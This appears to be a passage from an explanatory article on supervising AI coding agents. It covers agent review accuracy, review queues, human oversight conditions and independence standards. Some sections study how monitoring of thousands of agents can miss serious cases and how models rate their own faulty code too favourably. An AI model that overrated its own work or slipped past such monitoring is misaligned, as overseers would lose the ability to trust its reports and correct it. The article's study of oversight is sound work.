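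The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human changes, all of which the projects had already judged good enough to merge. This suggests a real false-alarm rate of roughly 32%, far above the 10% in the worked example. At 32%, reviewers in that example would send back about 26 of the 80 sound changes. But the maintainers rated the human changes, on average, as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many rejections were probably over details. They also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

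METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. Under the assessor's procedure, many of these changes should be returned for revision rather than rejected. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". The exact gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is probably out of date, but the types of fault that the tests missed are still worth checking for.

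Expert judgement matters more when no test can define success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question. One of each original paper's authors then graded the result.

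The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all their technical problems, but both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. The author who reviewed that paper called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours.

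The agents' papers failed because their experiments could not support their conclusions, and only someone who understood the research question could judge that. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents provided scripts to reproduce their results, so an assessor who only ran the code and looked for shortcuts would have found little wrong.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But separate AI reviews raised many of the same objections, so prejudice alone does not seem to explain the rejections. The researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

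### AI as a reviewer

Assessors cannot spend days on each change the way these experts did, so many teams want AI to do some of the reviewing. Yang and colleagues built the most thorough test of how well AI reviews code. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, found the pull requests that had introduced them, and asked agents to review those pull requests without telling them there was a bug. The test has 1,000 such tasks, plus 800 from a company's private code.

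On the open-source tasks, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, found 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

Human reviewers caught 50% of the same bugs because the test was designed so that half of its tasks use bugs that reviewers noticed before the change was merged and half use bugs they missed. The useful result is that the agent found 64.2% of the bugs reviewers had missed. Together, the original reviewers and the agent would have found 82.1% of the bugs, which is all of the first half and 64.2% of the second.

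The 82.1% counts a bug as found if either the person or the agent noticed it. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which looks less hopeful, required a single joint answer, so the two results measure different things. A team will get close to 82.1% only if its assessors rarely dismiss a correct comment from the agent.

People may dismiss more comments if many are wrong, and the test does not measure how many are. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and each task had one known bug. The other comments could be false alarms or could identify real faults that nobody had recorded. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company, where developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. The developers also took longer on average to close their pull requests.

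AI reviewers also do worse where context matters most. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Agents had more difficulty with large changes, as people do, and with pull requests that fixed an earlier bug. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. This suggests having agents look for failures and people judge whether the team will be able to maintain the code.

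The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. If a model writes code based on a wrong assumption about how payment notices work, another copy of it could make the same assumption and approve the code.

In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both a code comment and the pull request description. In another, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Yang and colleagues also tried combining three reviews. Three by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 53.6% of those they had missed. Three by different models found 66.8% and 52.8%, so using different models did not help. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% and 49.0% at less than a third of the cost.

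This result suggests that current models miss many of the same bugs, but it does not settle the objection. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them, and the test does not compare a model's reviews of its own code with its reviews of another model's.

Tech Trenches describes an engineer who has two agents review code written by another copy of the same model. One of them caught a serious security hole that let any user write in anyone else's chat by changing an identifier in the request. But both agents also defended a design in which a single rule blocked every interaction for visitors who had not logged in, which hid the "copy" button from them. Copying text changes nothing on the server, so the engineer separated it from the buttons that did need a login. A fresh copy of a model can evidently notice a slip, but it may accept a mistaken premise as readily as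 the original did. This is one engineer's experience, and human reviewers accept mistaken premises too.

The results were similar for two research papers written by agents. One agent requested AI reviews of its drafts over about fifteen rounds, and none recommended acceptance. But the reviews usually amounted to a "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and listed the fatal problems among many small ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as discerning. Their results, like those of Yang and colleagues, give some idea of how often bad work is caught, but not of how often good work is wrongly flagged.

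Teams can get more from an AI reviewer by telling it what they care about and giving it knowledge of the project. In the test by Yang and colleagues, asking for a fuller list of findings, ranked by severity, also helped most models at little extra cost, though it barely changed Opus 5's results. Yang and colleagues would let agents review code without a person only when a change is narrow and little depends on it.

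The shop's email fix shows why. An agent might well notice that two simultaneous notices produce two emails, because the fault is visible in the changed code. But the agent would need the payment provider's manual to question the 24-hour limit, and somebody at the shop would have to know that the manual mattered.

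## How much agent work a team can direct and assess

An agent can work through the night, but a person still has to answer its questions and check its results. This limits how many agents a director can keep working and how many finished changes a team's assessors can check. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of each limit.

### The director's limit

Research on people controlling several robots at once offers a formula for the director. The neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. The interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. A robot's full cycle takes both together but occupies the operator only for the interaction time, so

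number of agents = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, each cycle takes 16 minutes, so one person can direct 16 / 4 = 4 agents. While the director deals with one agent, the other three are working.

If the director also spends 6 minutes assessing the result of each cycle, each agent needs 10 minutes of the director's time per cycle, and the limit falls to 22 / 10 = 2.2 agents. Output falls even further, from 15 cycles an hour to 6, because each cycle takes the director 10 minutes instead of 4.

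Letting agents run for longer helps less when their work also takes longer to check, as it usually does. If the unattended run grows from 12 minutes to an hour, the formula allows 16 agents. But if the assessment grows in proportion, from 6 minutes to 30, the limit is only 94 / 34, or about 2.8 agents.

The formula assumes that all the agents are alike, that they need attention at regular intervals, and that the director does nothing else. In practice, two agents often finish at the same time and one has to wait. If running and attention times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a director with four agents completes about 12 cycles an hour instead of 15. Each agent waits about 4 minutes per cycle, even though the director is idle a fifth of the time.

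Switching between agents takes time too, because the director has to remember what each one was doing. If that adds 2 minutes to every cycle in the first example, the limit drops from 4 agents to 18 / 6 = 3. Switching probably takes longer when the agents work on unrelated tasks.

To use the formula, a team can time a few dozen cycles. The neglect time should end when the agent goes off course, even if it keeps running. An agent that works for an hour without asking a question, but tends to build on a mistake after 20 minutes, has a neglect time of 20 minutes.

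### The assessor's limit

Finished changes reach an assessor at irregular times and wait their turn. Suppose the assessor can review c changes a day and a changes arrive. Let W be the average time, in days, from a change's arrival to the end of its review. If each change stays for W days, there are a × W changes in the queue at any moment. A new arrival has to wait for all of those and then for its own review, and each review takes 1/c days, so

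W = (a × W + 1) / c

which rearranges to

W = 1 / (c − a)

For an assessor who can do 10 reviews a day, the formula gives:

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity | Average time until the review is done | Changes in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 9.5 changes a day nearly doubles the work but makes each change take ten times as long to get through assessment. At 10 a day, the queue never stops growing. A team whose assessor has half an hour to spare each day is already close to the point where delays rise sharply, though a manager may see that spare time as room for more agents.

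This simple queue assumes random arrivals, review times that vary widely, and one assessor who takes the changes in order. Steadier work shortens the wait, so if every review took exactly the same time, a change would take about 1 day instead of 2 at 9.5 arrivals a day. Returned work lengthens the wait because it adds reviews. If eight new changes arrive each day and a fifth of them come back once for another look, the assessor has 9.6 reviews to do a day, and the average time for each, including the wait, rises from half a day to two and a half days.

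### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized business software company where pull requests outgrew the capacity to review them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

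The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

AI may not account for the whole increase. To estimate its part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By April 2026, the estimated gain was 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about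 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average. The pull requests were also larger, so the number of lines per reviewer may have more than tripled.

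| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the percentage that got a written comment from a person fell even though the number rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

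In the simple queue, waiting times grow without limit once arrivals exceed capacity. A company won't let that happen, and this one instead let changes through with less human attention. Delays also grew. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures don't measure how much worse the reviews became. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which looks more like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work.

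He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer of them. The company was also close to ideal for adopting AI, with generous budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains.

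Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators" of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so some of them were already working without much review.

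He et al. likewise found that a developer's AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other work. Both results suggest that the volume of work reduces review more than any decision to trust AI does.

Some of the code that goes unreviewed is code a team would most want reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. People who did not own the code submitted 67.5% of the AI-assisted pull requests. Projects approved contributions from developers with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Part of the reason might be that newcomers often start with small, simple changes.

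### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records and AI usage data with calendars, surveys, hiring decisions and 17 interviews. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, and the others work at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the software company Atlassian.

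In March 2026, agents worked more hours than employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio in the research departments was 19 to 1.

These ratios compare agents' running time with employees' working hours, so they don't measure the director's limit. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* says that the study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. For agents, it adds up the running time of each agent and any subagents (helpers that an agent starts itself), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An engineer who directs one agent with five subagents, all running throughout the working week, would therefore have a ratio of six to one while dealing with a single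 agent. The ratio also doesn't measure the value of an hour of agent work.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the figure as a share of delays, but Diario TI, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* report it as a share of session time. If it is a share of session time, an agent waits 48 minutes for its next instruction for every 12 minutes it works. Employees evidently had more sessions open than they could keep busy, or left them open while they did something else.

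Letting agents wait may be sensible. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the earlier example with random times, going from four agents to six raises the director's output from about 12 cycles an hour to 14, though each agent then waits about 9 minutes per cycle. If an idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, the extra waiting is worth it.

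The time needed to read agents' work is a more direct sign of strain. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents write many notes only for their own use, so nobody has to read everything, but people do have to decide what to skip.

Employees responded with "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as writing instructions for agents and building tools to track them. Meta-work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today, though its share of people's time may differ. In an April survey reported by Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), 20% of staff said their work had moved from doing tasks to "managing Claudes".

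The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. Infobae reports that Anthropic attributes this to people needing to confirm decisions together that one person used to make alone. Inc. Russia notes that part of the increase came from growth in staff, now more than 3,500, and from hiring more non-technical people. The 16% figure leaves out the effect of hiring more non-technical people, but technical staff still work in a bigger company with more colleagues to consult.

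The study's most widely reported finding is that junior staff's share of the technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%. In the company's April survey, roughly one in three managers leading machine-learning teams, and one in five in software engineering, said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

The fall from 27% to 9% is in the junior share of technical hires, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring had also tripled, the number of junior hires would be unchanged. NDTV confirms that the number of technical hires grew, but doesn't report by how much. The managers' answers make AI a plausible cause of the fall in share, but a fast-growing company may also want experienced people for other reasons.

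Per person, engineers made about 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) in May 2026 as in December 2025, and legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not. The adopters' code output rose sharply, but people with ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt agents. Agents' code and people's code did not differ on several measures of how often people later corrected or deleted it, although Diario TI adds that these measures do not capture every aspect of quality.

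The study makes a good case that attention is scarce at Anthropic. It does not measure how many agents a person can direct before starting to miss faults, so a ratio of six to one could reflect excellent supervision or very little.

### Why more code may not mean more software

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. With a 180% rise in coding activity, each release would take more than twice as much of it as before.

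A slow review queue would produce this pattern, because the number of releases can't grow faster than the slowest step before them. It could also be that developers use AI for experiments they never meant to release, or that each release contains more. The flat downloads are harder to interpret because they depend on demand for the software as well as its quality.

The usual measures of a software team can miss this kind of bottleneck. DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption at 90%, but He and colleagues argue that DORA's measures of software delivery are still based on the assumption that people write the code. In their analysis, one of these measures, the lead time for changes, runs from the first commit to the merge, so a team could shorten it by dropping human review.

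In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) used a simulation to study how a team should divide its money between developers and agents. The simulated team works in sprints, and agents fill eight roles, including writing features, fixing bugs, reviewing code and testing. Developers have a fixed number of hours, and each agent in five of the roles uses up some of them, much as in the robot formula. Bugs missed before a release add to the cost. Herbold searched for the cheapest team that could keep up with demand in each of 432 scenarios, which varied the agents' abilities and prices and the cost of bugs.

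Escaped bugs were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. More capable agents saved more money than cheaper ones, partly because they needed less supervision. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but weaker agents did not consistently save money. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs and left most new features to the agents. At realistic development speeds, the best teams still spent more on people than on agents.

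An important assumption in the simulation is that the agents that review code and look for security faults need no supervision, and that their findings go straight to the list of bugs to fix. On a real team, someone has to decide whether an automated reviewer's comment is right. If this takes much time, the model overstates the case for heavy spending on AI review.

### Ways to ease the limits

A team whose reviews have fallen behind can hire more assessors or change what reaches them. Four common remedies are smaller changes, sampling by risk, automated triage and limits on work in progress, though each has drawbacks.

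Smaller changes are easier to understand, and reviewers seem to accept fewer faulty ones when the code is simple. But the assessor needs time in every review to learn what the change is for, however small it is. Suppose each review takes 48 minutes, 8 of them spent on background, and the team splits every change in two. Each half now takes 28 minutes, so the assessor can review about 17 halves a day. With five changes a day, each half clears review in 0.14 days, compared with 0.2 days for a whole change. With eight changes a day, splitting raises the time from 0.5 to about 0.9 days, and with nine, the halves arrive faster than the assessor can review them, so the queue keeps growing. A team with spare review capacity should split its changes for both speed and accuracy, but a team near its capacity has to cut the number of reviews first.

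Sampling by risk directly reduces the number of changes an assessor has to review. Say the online shop's agents produce 20 changes a day and its assessor can review 10. The assessor reads all four changes that involve payments or customer data, plus a random quarter of the other 16. That makes eight reviews a day, and each reviewed change takes half a day on average to get through review.

Skipping review of the 12 low-risk changes each day lets through defects that the assessor would have caught. If 2% of these changes are defective and the assessor catches 60% of defects, that adds 12 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.144 defects a day, or about one every seven working days. At $40 a review, the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost implies that skipping these reviews saves the shop money if such a defect costs less than about $3,300 on average.

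The sample has to be random, because the shop cannot tell whether the 2% is still right from changes the assessor picked for looking interesting. The risk rating can also be wrong, for example when a layout change hides the button for cancelling an order. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, to set targets for how many reviews people do and how thorough these are, and to track the code that people no longer read.

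Automated triage has software look at everything and pass only some cases to a person. It can cover far more work than a sample, but the team then depends on what the software notices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, because those bugs had got past good engineers, but the review would still have missed about two-thirds of them. The share also doesn't measure how many false alarms people would have had to read.

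According to Anthropic's September 2026 measurements, its monitoring covered about 30,000 agents, and about 50 priority cases a week reached people, or one for every 600 agents. If each case took two hours to investigate, three people could handle them all, whereas watching 30,000 agents directly would overwhelm any staff.

These figures show that triage can reduce the work to a manageable amount, but not how many serious cases it missed. People would receive 50 cases a week whether the monitoring caught 50 of 55 serious cases or 50 of 500. A fall in that number could mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitoring is getting worse.

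To learn about missed cases, people have to examine some of the work that the software did not flag. Even then, rare problems are hard to rule out. If they check 300 randomly chosen agents and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of all agents could still have a problem, at 95% confidence. That would be 300 out of 30,000 agents. Planting known problems gives a better estimate of how often the monitoring catches problems, but only for the kinds they plant.

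A team can also control the queue by limiting work in progress. It sets a maximum number of changes that may await review, and directors start nothing new while the queue is full. For the assessor who can review 10 changes a day and receives 9.5, a limit of four changes, including the one under review, cuts the average time in the queue from 2 days to about a quarter of a day. In the simple model, the team then has to turn away 18% of its changes, so it finishes about 7.8 a day.

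A real team would lose less than that, because a task can stay on the backlog until there is room for it. Waiting also does less harm to an idea than to finished code, which may come to conflict with other people's edits. A director who cannot start another agent has time to review a colleague's change, which raises the team's capacity when it needs more. Keeping to the limit is difficult because agents will sit idle while there is work to give them, and a manager who judges the team by its number of pull requests will see that number fall.

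## Independence of the assessor and responsibility for the result

A team that is short of reviewers can save time by letting the person who directed an agent also approve its work. This is usually fine for new wording on a help page, but risky when a mistake would have serious consequences. The director tends to overlook the same things in review as when writing the brief, and usually wants the work to be finished. Giving the director more time to read the code solves neither problem.

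### Independence in older engineering standards

The simplest safeguard is two-person approval, in which one person prepares an action and another must agree before it takes effect. Banks use it for large payments, and many code repositories can block authors from approving their own pull requests. If the repository lists an agent as the author, however, the director may count as the second person and approve a change that nobody else has seen. A team can prevent this by treating whoever directed the agent as the author.

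A second person may still depend on the first, for example when a junior engineer reviews their manager's change. Large engineering projects therefore use independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate group checks that a product meets its requirements and its users' needs. National Academies Press describes independence as the group's freedom to work without interference or restraint. NASA's IV&V programme justifies the expense by citing problems with the space shuttle and the International Space Station that came to light well into operation, despite the work of the agency's best engineers. The programme has an interest in justifying that expense.

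The main standard for this work is IEEE 1012, whose current edition came out from IEEE (2025). According to JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, the 2012 edition calls for three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the checkers took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem. With agent-written code, they would write some tests themselves instead of relying on the agent's.
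- Managerial: the checkers decide what to examine and how, and they report their findings without needing the project manager's permission.
- Financial: somebody outside the project controls the budget for checking, so the project cannot cut it when money runs short.

A director who starts a second agent to review the first one's work usually writes the reviewer's instructions, decides what it sees and can stop it at any time. Such a reviewer has no managerial independence, however good its model is.

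Financial independence is easy to lose. Virginia Tech requires IV&V for its very high-risk information technology projects, but the development organisation pays for it out of the project's budget. National Academies Press warns that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V just when they should expand it. Software teams face the same pressure when reviewers have to fit reviews into a schedule already full of feature work.

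Europe's railways go further by making the assessor a distinct role. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), also known as EN 50716, is the current standard for railway software. It has separate clauses for testing, verification, validation, assessment and quality assurance, and another for the independence of roles. LDRA, which sells testing tools for such software, reports that the standard contains detailed requirements for organisational independence and draws attention to how commercial pressure can compromise safety decisions. An assessor in this sense judges whether the software and the process behind it are fit for purpose, so the job is closer to METR's review of Anthropic than to a colleague's review of a pull request.

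All of these rules become stricter as risk rises. LDRA notes that a railway project no longer needs an assessor at "basic integrity", the lowest level. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005) sets minimum checking tasks for each of four integrity levels. Virginia Tech asks medium-risk projects only to consider independent verification and validation (IV&V).

The online shop already divides work this way, since a colleague assesses everything riskier than the help page. When moving customers' payment details, the shop could go further and choose an assessor who does not report to the project's manager and has time set aside for the job.

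### What a second reviewer adds

Independence also has a statistical meaning. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But reviewers often miss the same defects. Let m be the share each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same defects. The share that gets past both is

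m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the rate at which both reviewers would miss if they were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often their misses coincide than they would by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%.

If the first reviewer misses 40 of 100 defects, an independent second reviewer with the same miss rate would catch 24 of those 40. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 12. In general, the second reviewer catches an additional m(1 − m)(1 − r) of all defects, where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit at any miss rate.

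A weaker second reviewer with a different outlook can be as useful as a stronger one who resembles the first reviewer. If the first reviewer misses 40% of defects, an independent second reviewer who misses 70% would reduce the share that gets through to 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

No reporting structure can make r zero, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. Even if the two have never met, both will miss (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25% of the defects, a correlation of about 0.38. An assessor from another company would probably lower r, but would still tend to miss the hard defects.

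### A second agent as the second reviewer

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over from human reviewers. To catch defects that a single agent misses, it mainly proposes that several independent agents, potentially based on different models, agree before a change goes through. This requirement would also block more sound changes. If two independent agents each wrongly reject 10% of sound changes, together they will block 19%. The paper acknowledges that a family of models that both writes and reviews code may have correlated blind spots in the two tasks.

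Part of a model's bias toward its own work comes from rating it in the same conversation that produced it, which is easy to avoid. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate how likely code changes were to be correct. They then measured how often a randomly chosen working change got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When the change appeared in a new conversation as something the user had submitted, the score was 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated its own change in the same response, and to 0.92 when it did so in its next turn. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect changes.

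This effect depended on whether the code appeared as part of the model's own earlier output. Just telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect. A team should therefore start each AI review in a new conversation and present the code as material to check. The tests covered models up to GPT-5, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

A new conversation does not change what the model knows. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)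 also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, unlike r in the formula, which describes how often they are wrong together. This agreement still matters for review. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

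In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran an experiment closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The figures for the mixed pair give a rough value for r. Claude missed 63% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 36% of the errors. Both missed 43%, which implies that r is about 0.31 and that the models' misses were correlated even though the models came from different developers.

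The experiment doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the gain. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring program also matched words against descriptions in Korean, and most of Claude's reviews in this comparison were in English, which may have lowered its scores. In the larger test by Yang and colleagues, combining different models did not help. Switching to another developer's model is worth trying, but a team shouldn't count that model's review as independent approval.

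A reviewer who has only the code cannot detect some errors. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs that broke specialist rules and had four AI reviewers check the code five times each. One function calculated an aircraft's fuel reserve but swapped the required times for jets and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught the error, and it did so in every run. Claude's reviews presented the swapped times as the official rule. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed the error in every run.

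Automated tests written from the rules caught both bugs. The comparison favours the tests because their writer knew where the bugs were, and a handful of invented examples cannot show how common such errors are. But the reasoning also holds for real projects. If no reviewer knows a rule, such as the payment provider's three-day limit on repeated notices, adding reviewers will not reveal that the code breaks it.

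### What an accountable overseer needs

Most writers want a person to answer for a change, however many agents review it. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the literature consistently treats accountability as the part of the work that stays human. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, argues that a person should answer for the work because an agent can make a decision but cannot bear its consequences. These arguments do not settle whether that person can judge the work well.

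Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects enough to prevent harm.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
- Self-control: the person is free to decide, can stay attentive and can carry the decision out.
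- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger motive pulling the other way.

Under this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight also requires the fourth, good intentions. Each condition can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the situation.

Suppose the shop's agent submits 900 changed lines of refund code at 5:40 p.m. on a Friday, 20 minutes before the release. The approver has already done eight reviews that day.

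| Condition | The approver's situation | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can reject the change, but the release manager can merge it anyway | A repository rule that blocks merging without approval |
| Epistemic access | Has 20 minutes and no copy of the provider's refund rules | A smaller change, more time and the rules |
| Self-control | Is too tired to concentrate | A daily limit on reviews |
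| Fitting intentions | Will get a bonus if the release goes out on time | An approver with nothing to gain from the date |

The approver meets none of the conditions, but the repository will still record a human approval. Moving the release to Monday would ease the time pressure and tiredness, but the release manager could still overrule the approver and the bonus would still reward a quick approval. The approver's power to reject fits what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference.

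The conditions also explain why directors approving their own agents' work is a problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and check that an AI hiring tool is fair. If the only way to correct an unfairness is to interview candidates who look weaker, the two duties conflict. A director has a similar conflict between finishing the work and finding reasons to hold it back. But the director often knows more about the change than anyone else, so the team can have the director explain it and someone else decide whether to approve it.

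Approvers can improve their epistemic access without longer reviews. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, argue that people cannot read everything agents produce, and that making them try leads to review fatigue. They propose that people examine the evidence for relying on the work, such as its key decisions, assumptions and likely points of failure. But the agent would supply much of this evidence, so an approver should have at least one piece from another source, such as a test the approver wrote or a result from the live product.

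*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions by suggesting that people may be more likely to have fitting intentions if they find their work motivating and satisfying. An approver who only clicks through pull requests all day has little reason to care about each one.

### Two criticisms of human oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and found that they give people oversight tasks they mostly cannot do. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. An engineering manager could make the same mistake by giving an untested agent access to the payment code because a person approves every change.

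Green would move the burden of proof to the organisation. Before adopting a system, it would have to show that the system suits the task and that the people overseeing it can do what the policy requires.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but they point to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Practising on examples that contain errors can help people notice real ones. Sterz and colleagues also describe a design in which the machine offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. A person decides only when the set has more than one answer. On some tasks, people working from the set were more accurate.

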